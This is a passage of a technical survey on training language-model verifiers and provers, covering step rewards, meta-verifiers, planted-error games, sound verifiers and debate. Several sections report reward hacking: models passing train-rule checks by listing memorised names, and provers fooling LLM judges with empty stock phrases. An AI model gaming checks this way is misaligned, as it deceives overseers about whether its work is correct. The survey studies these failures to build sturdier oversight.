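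The step rewards also have problems. Dividing by $K$ is meant to stop the number of steps from affecting the reward, but the next calculation undoes this by comparing each step's reward with the average over all steps in the group. Suppose one solution has two steps, another has ten, and the verifier accepts all twelve. Each step earns 0.5 in the short solution and 0.1 in the long one, and the average is about 0.17. Every step of the long solution falls below average, so the step rewards discourage that solution even though the verifier found no fault in it. *STRIDE* (2026), which starts from this kind of joint training, reports more generally that the verifier's step rewards are hard to align with the true outcome, which makes the generator's updates unreliable.

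One of the sample checks in *RL Tango* has a right verdict with partly false reasons. The problem asks for how many integers $n$ the expression

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(n^2)-(\log n)^2}{\log n-3}}$$

is a real number, with logarithms to base 10. The generator answers 1,000, but the right answer is 901. The verifier rejects a step that lists ranges for $\log n$, on the grounds that an integer cannot lie between 0 and 1. It has confused $n$ with $\log n$. It correctly finds two sign errors later on, but its own recount gives 899. The final verdict, "incorrect", would earn full marks for correctness in training, while the generator would lose reward for a harmless step.

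*RL Tango*'s trained verifier scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, where it must find the first wrong step in a solution. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with and without errors. A prompted instruction-tuned model of the same size and family scored 32.6, and the best process reward model of similar size scored 42.1. *RL Tango*'s verifier did worse than the process reward model on the two easier parts of the benchmark but much better on the two harder ones, scoring 37.8 against 22.9 on olympiad problems. Since the verifier was trained without step labels, these results are good evidence that rewarding verdicts can improve the checking of steps, even if many criticisms remain false.

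It is less clear whether the joint training caused the improvement. *RL Tango* tests this with 1.5B models on a toy task, joining the last letters of a list of words. The verifier's scores kept rising when the generator trained too, but soon levelled off when only the verifier trained. However, the two verifiers were judging different generators' solutions, and a better generator's solutions may be easier to judge. A ProcessBench score for a verifier trained against a fixed generator would settle the question, but there isn't one. The toy task does show that a poor verifier can harm the generator. With the verifier frozen, the generator made no progress for 20 steps and finished behind one trained without a verifier.

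*RL Tango* also argues that sampled verdicts make the reward harder to hack than a fixed score. Sampling adds noise, but the noise averages out over many attempts. If the verifier accepts one kind of false step 90% of the time and the corresponding true step 60% of the time, the false step still gets a higher reward on average.

### Checking whether the criticisms are real

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, attack the problem of invented errors directly. Their verifier reads a mathematical proof, lists its flaws and gives it a score $s'$ of 0 for a fundamentally flawed proof, 0.5 for minor errors or gaps, or 1 for a complete proof. Experts supplied the true scores $s$ for the first round of data, on model-written proofs sampled from a pool of 17,503 competition problems. The first version of the reward was

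$$R_{\text{format}}\cdot\big(1-|s'-s|\big),$$

where the first factor is 1 if the text has the required form and 0 otherwise.

Partial credit gives a denser signal than a yes-or-no reward, but it rewards hedging. If the three true scores are equally common, a verifier that always answers 0.5 earns 0.67 on average, while one that always answers 0 or always answers 1 earns 0.5. The reward also does not depend on the flaws the verifier lists, so, as Shao and colleagues point out, a verifier can earn full reward on a flawed proof while inventing its criticisms.

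They therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge the verifier's analysis. It checks whether the alleged flaws exist and whether they justify the score. Experts graded a sample of analyses to provide its training data. Its quality score then became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Because the factors multiply, a verifier that gives the right score but worthless criticisms now earns no reward. The meta-verifier's task is also easier than the verifier's, since confirming that a named line contains an error takes less work than finding the error. But the meta-verifier catches omissions less readily, because when the verifier overlooks a flaw, it has no false criticism to refute.

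With the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its proof scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier that measured this rise had also supplied the reward, so some of the rise may come from analyses that score higher with the meta-verifier without being more correct. Expert grading of the new analyses would have been stronger evidence. The unchanged accuracy suggests that invented criticisms had not been causing the wrong scores.

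The generator's reward combines the verifier's score for its proof with a mark for assessing its own work:

$$0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score and $s'$ is the score the generator gives itself. If the self-analysis passes the second check, a proof that the verifier scores 0 earns 0.24 when the generator also scores it 0, and nothing when the generator scores it 1. A proof that both score 1 earns 1, even if it is false, because the formula does not use the true label. This reward is close to the one Kirchner and colleagues give a prover trained only to be convincing, though it does not specifically favor false proofs, as a sneaky prover's reward does.

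Each iteration trained the verifier first, then a generator initialized from the verifier's weights. From the second iteration on, the verifier started from a checkpoint that combined verification and generation skills. This sharing helps the generator check its own work, but it could also make the verifier likely to miss the same flaws as the generator.

The later labels raise the same concern. In the last two iterations, Shao and colleagues replaced human scoring with many verifier analyses of each proof. A proof got the lowest score that any analysis gave it if enough of the analyses with that score survived the second check, and it got 1 if no analysis found a genuine flaw. This works well for flaws that the verifier sometimes finds. If the verifier finds a given flaw in 10% of its analyses, 64 analyses will all miss it only about once in 850 proofs. But when a proof's only flaw is one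 the verifier never finds, the proof is labelled "correct", and the next verifier learns to accept that flaw. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts but give no figures.

Their contest results test the verifier somewhat harder. For each problem, the system kept 64 candidate proofs and revised them in response to criticism for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 checks. This process searches for proofs the verifier will approve, so a weak verifier would have approved a false one. Experts then graded the best proofs. The system fully solved 20 of the 24 problems from three competitions, including 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam, and those 20 proofs had passed all 64 checks. For the other problems, the system usually identified real flaws in its own proofs. The sample of 20 proofs is small, and the generator was meant to write correct proofs, not deceptive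 ones. But this is better evidence than the company's comparison with rival models on 91 easier problems, because the final verifier graded that comparison and the winning generator had been trained to satisfy it.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) ties the second check more closely to expert judgement. Its meta-verifier rewards each analysis for agreeing with an expert's findings on the same proof, so there is a reference for the flaws as well as for the score. The finished system also accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all accept it. On held-out proofs, it scored 82.1 on the benchmark's "Rough F1" measure, well above GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting. The eight-check rule lets fewer flawed proofs through but rejects more correct ones. If the checks are independent and each accepts a flawed proof 70% of the time, all eight accept it only 6% of the time, but a correct proof that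 each check accepts 95% of the time is accepted by all eight only 66% of the time.

Another approach is to make the criticism easy to check. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) trains verifiers of images, and found that marking the faulty region with a box worked substantially better than explaining the fault in words, when combined with separate training objectives. A box leaves less room than a written explanation for making up a plausible fault. For proofs, *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its supervision of steps on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check formal proofs.

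### Games with planted errors

In a planted-error game, a generator model alters correct steps, so the location of the mistake is known along with the label. This training is fully adversarial because the generator earns its reward by fooling the verifier.

In the game of Chen and colleagues, both players start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The critic first learned to write short critiques from about 21,800 examples, which a reasoning model drafted and GPT-4 condensed. It then trained for two rounds on the results of completed games. The critic writes an explanation, but its reward depends only on whether it judged the step correctly. It can therefore earn +1 for a false criticism of a step that is wrong for another reason.

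Their ablations are relevant to the problem of useless groups. For each planted error, the critic wrote four critiques, and Chen and colleagues built training pairs from cases where some were right and some wrong. In the first round, the critic's accuracy on single steps from ProcessBench rose from 70.8% to 76.8% with these pairs, and to 75.0% without them. In the second round, the new generator fooled the new critic in only 13.2% of games, and training on those games lowered the critic's accuracy to 72.0%. Training instead on games between the new generator and the old critic, which the generator won 32.5% of the time, raised it to 77.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that overfitting caused the drop. Another possible reason is that a critic that wins so often has few mistakes to learn from.

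(These percentages are not comparable with *RL Tango*'s 43.9, although both come from ProcessBench. Chen and colleagues asked for a verdict on one step at a time, with half the steps wrong, which is much easier than finding the first error in a whole solution. The same untrained 7B model scores 62.8 on their version and 32.6 on the other.)

Training against planted errors raised the critic's average accuracy on DeltaBench, which contains long solutions from reasoning models, from 54.9% to 60.5%. But it also made the critic miss more of the errors in these solutions, which matters for soundness. The share of wrong steps that it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%, while the share of correct steps that it accepted rose from 45.9% to 68.2%. On balanced data, the share of accepted steps that were correct still rose slightly, from 56% to 59%, because the critic accepted so many more correct steps.

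Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, change the generator's reward and update the players more often. Their verifier gives a bare verdict on each step, for +1 if right and −1 if wrong, and the generator earns

$$\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the step is wrong and the verifier accepts it,}\\ 0 & \text{if the step is wrong and the verifier catches it,}\\ -1 & \text{if the step is still correct.}\end{cases}$$

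Chen and colleagues give −1 in both of the last two cases. The middle value of 0 gives a weak generator something to learn from before it can fool the verifier, and it satisfies both conditions in Kirchner and colleagues' theorem. As with CGC, their reward that puts role-alignment first, the generator can improve its reward just by being wrong.

Both players used Llama-3.1-8B. Each trained for five updates while the other stayed frozen. Half of the verifier's data consisted of correct steps from solutions in MATH, a set of competition problems, and the other half consisted of errors planted by the current and earlier generators. Including earlier generators keeps old deceptions in the data. But the verifier may learn to distinguish the sources instead of judging correctness, because all the correct steps come from MATH and all the wrong ones from generators. Chen and colleagues reduce that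 risk somewhat by taking correct steps from several families of language models. *ProofVerifier* goes further by varying the problems, models and proof styles for both correct and incorrect examples.

The planted errors became subtler as training went on. In one problem, a die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all odd faces double, and if it is even, all even faces halve. The problem asks for the probability of rolling a 2 next. An early generator miscounted the odd faces. A later one correctly found a probability of 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even roll, but then took their plain average, 1/4. The right answer is 2/9, because the first roll is twice as likely to be even as odd.

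A program decides whether a planted step is really wrong, mainly by comparing its algebra and numbers with those of the original step. This takes little compute, but the program may count a true statement as an error because it differs from the original, and the verifier would then learn to reject valid alternatives. In Chen and colleagues' test, a language model tries to finish the solution from the altered step. This allows other routes to the answer, but it takes more compute and discards errors from which the model sometimes recovers.

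Juneja and colleagues also claim that their game converges quickly to a Nash equilibrium, because penalties for straying from the starting model make each player's objective strongly concave in its own strategy. That is not enough in general, because the penalties must also outweigh the effect of each player's changes on the other's incentives, a condition they assume without proving. In a footnote, however, they say they do not claim to find the equilibrium. The evidence for a practical benefit is stronger. Removing either the entropy bonus, which keeps strategies varied, or the optimiser designed for games lowered the accuracy of a solver guided by the verifier by four to six percentage points.

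A verifier trained this way learns only about errors that its opponent can produce. It accepted a proof that applied the alternating series test to

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{(-1)^{\lfloor\sqrt n\rfloor}}{\sqrt n},$$

although the signs do not alternate from term to term. It also accepted an inequality for concave functions where the function was not concave throughout. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator struggles to plant errors about the conditions of a theorem. Replacing the generator with a 13B model helped more than doing the same for the verifier, which fits this explanation, although the larger model also came from an older family.

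*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on planted errors did not learn to correct their own, even when the planted errors covered the plausible ones. Correcting oneself is a different task from judging someone else's work, so this does not contradict the gains above, but it shows that skill with planted errors may not carry over to real ones. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) extends the generator-against-detector game to invented facts, where no program can check whether the detector was right, so labels are harder to get.

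### Better solvers and better verifiers

The four systems reward different things, and the rewards determine which errors the verifier sees:

| System | What the generator is rewarded for | What the verifier is rewarded for | Order of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RL Tango* | A right answer, plus steps that the verifier accepts | A right verdict on the whole solution, plus format | Three generator updates, then one verifier update |
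| Shao and colleagues | A high score from the verifier and an accurate self-assessment | A score close to the label, with criticisms that pass a second check | A full verifier phase, then a full generator phase |
| Chen and colleagues | A wrong step that the critic misses | A right verdict on one step | Two rounds of games, with training after each |
| Juneja and colleagues | A wrong step, and more if the verifier misses it | A right verdict on one step | Five updates each in turn |

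A generator trained to be correct makes the kinds of mistakes that a verifier will usually meet in practice. But it makes fewer of them as it improves, and its training doesn't reward mistakes that the verifier misses. A generator trained to fool the verifier keeps making mistakes, and increasingly makes the ones the verifier misses, but these may be unlike natural errors, as the results on DeltaBench suggest. Nobody has trained the same verifier in both ways on the same problems, so the studies don't show which method gives the more accurate verifier. Training a verifier on both kinds of error seems sensible.

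Most of the reported gains are in the solver's accuracy. With GRPO, *RL Tango*'s generator averaged 46.1% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for one trained on final answers alone. Its accuracy on the 2025 AIME competition rose from 10% to 20%, which is three more problems out of 30. These gains show that the verifier's feedback was useful on that generator's solutions, but they do not measure how many errors the verifier accepts.

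Juneja and colleagues' main result also measures solvers, and it is doubtful. They report that guidance from their verifier raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points over the best rival, but plain averages of the scores in their table give a gain of 2.3 points. For one solver, the table lists the rival's average as 72.6%, though its five scores average 79.9%. Their claim that the rival gets worse with larger solvers depends on the 72.6% average. They report that the verifier itself had the best accuracy, precision and recall among the methods they compared on a sample of human-labelled steps.

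In a more telling experiment, Juneja and colleagues used the verifier as the reward when training a 12B model by GRPO. The model reached 86.8% on a standard set of 500 maths problems, compared with 80.0% when the reward was for a correct final answer and 83.0% when it came from the rival verifier. Optimising against the verifier therefore improved real accuracy. However, the training did not specifically reward wrong steps, so an attacker might still find many that the verifier accepts.

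Chen and colleagues come closest to measuring resistance to an attacker. Their second generator won 32.5% of its games against the original critic but only 13.2% against a critic trained for one round. The trained critic had never seen this generator's errors, so some of what it had learned applied to a new opponent. But the generator had learned to fool the original critic, not the trained one, and the paper reports no attack on the final critic.

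None of the four studies freezes its finished verifier and trains a new generator to fool it. High benchmark accuracy is a poor substitute for this test. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), models trained against established process reward models earned nearly perfect scores while their accuracy stagnated. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a language-model judge ended up approving 94% of answers when only 20% were right. If the verifier writes out its judgement, the test should also record whether each rejection identifies the real error. A verifier that rejects the generator's solutions for invented reasons may be relying on a cue that the next generator will remove.

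## Training the prover against a fixed verifier

Developers can avoid training a verifier by writing the check themselves. If the check is sound, no prover can get a wrong answer accepted, however long it trains, so nobody has to attack the verifier to test its reliability. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) studies this arrangement, training only the prover and using an ordinary program that a person has proved sound as the verifier.

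### A guarantee for every answer, success on average

The prover gives an answer $y$ to a problem $x$, and the verifier can question the prover over several rounds before accepting or rejecting the answer. The verifier must have a completeness error of zero and a soundness error of at most $s$. This bound on the soundness error holds even against a prover that has unlimited computing power and has read the verifier's code, as long as it doesn't know the verifier's random questions in advance.

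A trained prover will sometimes fail to prove a right answer, so Amit and colleagues measure its success on average. They call this measure verifiability:

$$\mathrm{ver}(\theta)=\Pr_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim P_\theta(x)}\big[V\text{ accepts}\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the prover's weights and $\mu$ is the distribution of problems. A prover with verifiability $\beta$ is right at least $\beta-s$ of the time. If $s=0$, the user also knows that each accepted answer is right, which average accuracy can never establish. With a positive $s$, the share of accepted answers that are right still depends on the prover's accuracy.

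Training rewards the prover only for getting the verifier to accept, as in the game that rewards convincingness alone. That reward let the prover exploit a learned verifier's mistakes, but a sound verifier has almost no mistakes the prover can exploit.

### Three ways to train the prover

Transcript learning starts from a collection of accepted conversations and trains the prover to reproduce its side of them. The objective is the agreement $A(\theta)$, the probability that the prover's messages match those in the accepted transcript exactly. Verifiability is at least as high as $A(\theta)$, because the verifier also accepts valid proofs that differ from the example. If $\alpha_t$ is the probability that the prover gives to the $t$-th token (word or symbol) of its part, the gradient is

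$$\nabla A(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_t\alpha_t\cdot\sum_t\nabla\log\alpha_t\Big].$$

The sum is the usual signal for next-token training, and the product, which is the probability of the whole transcript, scales it down. For a nine-token transcript and an untrained model that picks evenly among 210 tokens, the product is about $10^{-21}$, so training directly on this objective gives almost no signal at the start. Ordinary cross-entropy training leaves out the product and still maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of verifiability.

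Amit and colleagues prove that transcript learning reaches verifiability $1-\varepsilon$, on average, with a number of examples proportional to $C^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $C$ is the number of tokens in the proof. They assume that $A(\theta)$ is concave, and acknowledge that this is not true of deep networks in general.

The accepted transcripts can come from an honest prover, if an efficient one exists. Otherwise, developers may be able to start with solutions and construct problems from them. For example, factoring $p-1$ for a large prime $p$ is generally hard, but it is easy to choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn patterns in how the developers constructed the problems instead of a general method.

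Annotated transcript learning adds intermediate steps to the examples. The prover writes its working before each message, and a simple program removes it before the verifier reads the message. Kim and Lee used a separate translator to hide the solver's working from the verifier, but annotated transcript learning uses a single model with a private scratchpad.

The third method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, needs no example proofs. The prover generates its own attempts, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts:

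$$\nabla\,\mathrm{ver}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}[V\text{ accepts}]\cdot\sum_t\nabla\log\alpha_t\Big].$$

This is the gradient of verifiability itself, but every rejected attempt contributes zero. If the verifier accepts one attempt in 10,000, about four out of five batches of 2,048 attempts contain no accepted proof and leave the prover unchanged. A rejection also doesn't show whether the proof was nearly valid or nonsense. In the log-loss game, by contrast, the verifier's score can rise slightly when a failing prover improves its message. Amit and colleagues therefore suggest starting with transcript learning and switching to verifier feedback once the verifier accepts a reasonable share of proofs.

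### Proving a greatest common divisor

Amit and colleagues test the three methods on the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest whole number that divides two others. Given 212 and 159, the prover answers 53 and sends two integers, $z_0$ and $z_1$, as its proof. The verifier accepts if 53 divides both numbers and

$$212\,z_0+159\,z_1=53.$$

The prover can send $z_0=1$ and $z_1=-1$, since $212-159=53$. The verifier also finds that $212=4\times53$ and $159=3\times53$, so it accepts.

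Each half of the check catches a different error. A prover that claims 106 can satisfy the equation with $2\times212-2\times159$, but it fails the division test because 106 does not divide 159. A prover that claims 1 passes the division test but cannot satisfy the equation, because $212z_0+159z_1$ is always a multiple of 53. Only the true GCD passes both halves, so the soundness error is zero.

The prover was a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters, trained on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. On 1,000 new pairs, it achieved:

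| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcripts | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to write proofs lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. The larger loss came from correct answers without valid proofs, which a user who relies on the verifier would have to discard. These made up 38.5% of all answers after transcript learning, but only 2.6% with annotations.

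The annotations contained only the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding a GCD. A prover that had only learned to copy those steps would have failed on every pair of numbers that needed more steps. At each cutoff that Amit and colleagues tried, the prover proved more answers than it could have by copying.

The gain from verifier feedback is less certain, because the paper gives three different starting points. The table implies a rise from 60.3% to 78.3%, the text reports a rise from 40% to 79.3%, and a caption gives a start of 48%. Training was also slow. The single run lasted more than a month and took four million updates, or about eight billion attempts, while each annotated run took about 75 minutes. One possible reason is that the method only reinforces accepted attempts, whereas GRPO also compares them with rejected ones. Sparse acceptance cannot be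 the reason, since the verifier was already accepting at least 40% of proofs.

The GCD task is a good test of the training methods, but it gives little evidence of whether they are useful, because Euclid's algorithm finds the answer and the proof quickly without a neural network. Each new task also needs its own verifier and, with the current methods, its own prover.

A sound verifier prevents the prover from reward hacking the check, but it can exist only where someone can specify what a correct answer is. The GCD has an exact definition, while a good summary or business plan does not. Even a formal specification can fail to match what the user wanted, so a prover can send a valid proof of the wrong statement. Zhang and colleagues point out that checking a formal object does not show that it faithfully represents the original claim in ordinary language.

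### Checks that accept memorised answers

Many developers train language models against fixed checks that nobody has proved sound, usually under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Amit and colleagues describe RLVR as their verifier-feedback method with an added penalty for moving away from the starting model. Its guarantee depends entirely on whether the check is sound.

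*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a check that accepts memorised answers in place of rules. The model sees descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and must find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual check applies the proposed rule to the same trains and compares the results with the labels. A model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, which explains nothing and would not work on a new train.

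To detect this shortcut, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars but keep their properties, and then apply the same rule again. A rule about red cars still works, while a list of the old names fails. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one. Each model attempted 1,000 tasks in four tiers of difficulty:

| Model | Solved in the hardest tier | Shortcuts in all tiers |
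|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |

The original check would have scored GPT-5 nano at about 77% on the hardest tier, where the model solved only 3% of the tasks.

Eight models that Helff and colleagues classify as trained without RLVR took no shortcuts. They conclude that the behaviour is specific to RLVR-trained models, but they had to assume how the closed models were trained. OLMo-3 was trained with RLVR and took no shortcuts either. OLMo-3.1, which had the same setup but more reinforcement learning, took 13, which suggests that the amount of training matters.

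Their training experiment is better evidence of cause. They trained two copies of a 7B OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original check and one with the renamed check. In the run with the original check, the rewards from both checks rose together until about step 250. The original check's reward then kept rising while the renamed check's reward levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run with the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero.

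The renamed check removes the incentive to list names, but it is not sound either. A model could instead list each eastbound train's particular combination of properties. This answer would pass both checks, so the gap between them would not reveal it. Testing the rule on new trains would be a stronger check.

### How a rare shortcut spreads

Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning contributes to reward hacking. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In one, RLVR tolerates a verifier's false positives, and any reward hacking comes from the base model. In the other, training amplifies reward hacking.

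A calculation shows how both could be partly right. Suppose a developer repeatedly trains a model on its own accepted attempts. At first, one attempt in 10,000 uses a shortcut that always passes, and honest attempts pass 10% of the time. Each round multiplies the odds of the shortcut by ten, so after four rounds it accounts for half of all attempts. If honest attempts pass 90% of the time, the shortcut's share after four rounds is only about 1.5 in 10,000. The base model has to produce the first shortcut, but on hard tasks training can quickly make the shortcut dominant. In Helff and colleagues' tests, more than 90% of shortcuts occurred in the harder half of the tasks.

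*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that the complete training record gives no advantage in detecting incorrect responses that the verifier accepts, and that reward can rise while correctness falls. It proposes auditing some responses for actual correctness and using those labels to correct the direction of training. In simple simulated decision problems, this reduced reward hacking and increased correctness. But the developer again needs trustworthy labels, at least for a sample of responses.

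Developers can also look for defects before training starts, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* recommends. One defect it considers is a code check that runs only the tests shown to the model. Such a check can reward a program that does not implement the intended function.

### Model judges that accept empty answers

A fixed verifier can also be a language model that compares a response with a reference answer. The prover can learn to fool such a judge even though the judge has the right answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a collapsed training run in which the model was writing fewer than 30 tokens per response. It had learned to produce stock phrases that introduce a solution without giving one, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, consistently rewarded them.

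They then tested ten responses with no content, consisting of punctuation, blanks or introductory phrases, on five sets of questions. On a set covering many subjects, the judges accepted them at these rates:

| Judge | Average over the ten responses | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Omni-Judge, a specialised judge | 19.6% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
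| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude-4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Even the lowest rates in the table matter for training. A prover that finds the response the verifier accepts 4% of the time can give it for every problem. On problems the prover almost never solves, this may earn more reward than an honest attempt.

To fix this weakness, Zhao and colleagues retrained a judge with extra examples of empty answers. They took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples and made sure none of the ten test responses was among them. This resembles one round of verifier training in a prover-verifier game, except that people chose the type of deception.

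The fairest comparison is with an earlier judge that used the same 7B base model and the same 160,000 examples. That judge rejected nearly all the empty responses on the many-subject set, but it accepted one of them 11.5% of the time on a set of general reasoning questions, compared with 0.1% for the repaired judge. A larger, 32B version of the repaired judge still accepted a different empty response 5.1% of the time on the same questions. The repaired 7B judge's verdicts agreed closely with people's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the repair did not make it reject answers indiscriminately.

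Asking the judge to reason before its verdict, or taking a majority vote, did not reliably help and sometimes made things worse. Larger judges were often more vulnerable. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped substantially, perhaps because the judge could then do little except compare the response with the reference answer.

These acceptance rates cover only the ten responses on the list. Zhao and colleagues suggest studying phrases at the end of an argument, such as claims to have checked the result.

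### A person as the fixed verifier

A person can't run every check perfectly, but Zhang and colleagues show that a review can still have a guaranteed limit on false acceptance. They need two numbers for each check. If the person carries it out correctly, a false claim passes with probability at most $q$, whatever the prover says. The person carries it out correctly with probability at least $c$. In the worst case, every mistake lets the false claim through, so its chance of passing is at most

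$$\bar q=1-c\,(1-q).$$

The review starts with an evidence value of 1. Each passed check multiplies this value by $1/\bar q$, and a single failed check ends the review with a rejection. The person accepts the claim once the value reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. If the permitted checks run out first, the person rejects the claim.

For a false claim, the value rises by a factor of $1/\bar q$ with probability at most $\bar q$ and otherwise drops to zero, so it never increases on average. A quantity that starts at 1, never goes below zero and does not grow on average has at most a $\delta$ chance of ever reaching $1/\delta$. The guarantee therefore holds even if the prover adapts each reply to the conversation so far. If the prover gives an adequate reply with probability $a$ and reaching the threshold takes $n$ equally reliable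 checks, the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least $(ac)^n$.

Checking a matrix product shows how much the person's reliability matters. The prover claims that $C=AB$. The person picks a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes much less arithmetic than multiplying the matrices. If the claim is false, the two results differ at least half the time, so $q=0.5$. With $\delta=0.05$ and a prover that always replies adequately, a person who is right 99% of the time needs five passed checks and accepts a true claim at least 95% of the time. A person who is right 90% of the time needs six, and the guaranteed acceptance rate for true claims falls to 53%.

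Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with multiplying the matrices directly, given the same total effort. They assume that a person does the full multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time, and so accepts at most 6.2% of false claims. With the five small checks, the person accepts at most 3.3% of false claims and at least 91% of true ones. But if the full multiplication demands half as much attention, the person accepts at most 3.4% of false claims and at least 96.6% of true ones. The advantage of small checks therefore depends on how difficult each task is for people, and these figures are assumptions rather than measurements.

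Small checks are also useless if each has little chance of finding an error. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule with 100 requirements. If one is broken, a random check finds it only 1% of the time. With $c=0.9$ and $\delta=0.05$, the person needs more than 300 passed checks, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule is practically zero.

The person must also be reliable when a prover presents accurate information in a confusing way. An average success rate from cooperative sessions is not enough to show this, and Zhang and colleagues did not test their protocol with people.

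They did run simulations in which a small language model, Haiku 4.5, was the verifier and questioned a larger prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, without prescribed checks or an evidence threshold. On 198 difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 6.1% of deliberately wrong answers, or 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model, a difference that could be due to chance. When Sonnet tried to answer correctly, Haiku accepted 7 of its 47 wrong first answers (14.9%) without revision. These mistakes were probably on harder questions, which Haiku would also have found difficult to judge. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, Haiku accepted 158 first answers without revision. Only 15% of those were right, compared with 19% of all Sonnet's first answers.

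## Training when the right answers are unknown

Cross-entropy, pairwise losses and rewards for a right verdict all require developers to know which solutions are correct. The reward for a sneaky prover does too, because that prover has to give a wrong answer. The theory in *Verify to Amplify* (2026), which analyses how a model can learn to check reasoning step by step, has the same requirement. It assumes that one of the verifiers the model could learn always agrees with an oracle.

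Developers who know the answers have little need for a verifier during training. As Kenton, Janzer and colleagues point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), they could reward a model directly for matching those answers. A learned verifier would be most valuable for tasks with no answer key, such as open-ended research or summarising very long documents. For these tasks, developers can train a verifier on problems with known answers and hope that it also works on problems without them, or they can leave correctness out of the reward and score opposing provers only on whether they persuade a judge.

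### Hoping that checking carries over

A verifier that has learned to redo calculations and check each step against the question might also apply those skills to unfamiliar problems. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jacob Pfau says he expects language models to keep generalising usefully from verifiable domains to less verifiable ones. He thinks the practical value of debate depends on how many resources it takes to make this generalisation more reliable.

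Some evidence suggests that models can check work at the edge of their ability. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult maths problems, models judged the steps of their own solutions, and their verdicts were scored against human annotators' verdicts. Each model judged more of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. A model that accepted every step would score its share of correct steps, so a higher score means that it rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. However, a model that gets most steps wrong could also get a higher score by rejecting every step. The result also does not show that training on easier, labelled problems produces the ability to check, or that this ability would withstand a prover trained to deceive.

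Verifiers trained with labels have had mixed results on unfamiliar solutions. *RL Tango*'s verifier did much better than a rival on olympiad problems, but Chen and colleagues' critic caught fewer errors in long solutions after training than before. Both results came from benchmarks with known answers, and developers without such answers cannot tell which of the two outcomes they have. The frozen-verifier test doesn't help either, because someone has to recognise the errors the verifier accepts. Developers could leave one labelled domain out of training and test on it, but the result would still have to carry over to the unlabelled domain.

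### Paying provers to disagree

In a debate, two provers argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides which is more convincing. If $j$ is the judge's probability that prover A is right, a zero-sum reward is

$$R_A=2j-1,\qquad R_B=1-2j.$$

In debate, each prover gains what the other loses, and neither reward is calculated from the true answer. In consultancy, a single prover argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and its reward is the judge's confidence in that answer. Consultancy also needs no labels, but nobody has an incentive to point out the prover's mistakes.

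Competition between provers can cancel tricks that work equally well for true and false answers. Suppose the evidence moves a judge's log-odds for an answer to 1 if the answer is true and −1 if it is false, and a confident tone adds 2. A consultant who uses this tone raises the log-odds to 3 for a true answer and 1 for a false one, so the judge accepts both. In a debate, both provers can use the tone, and the judge still prefers the true answer by 3 to 1. The effects no longer cancel if the trick works better for false answers or if only one prover discovers it.

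### Better debaters, the same judge

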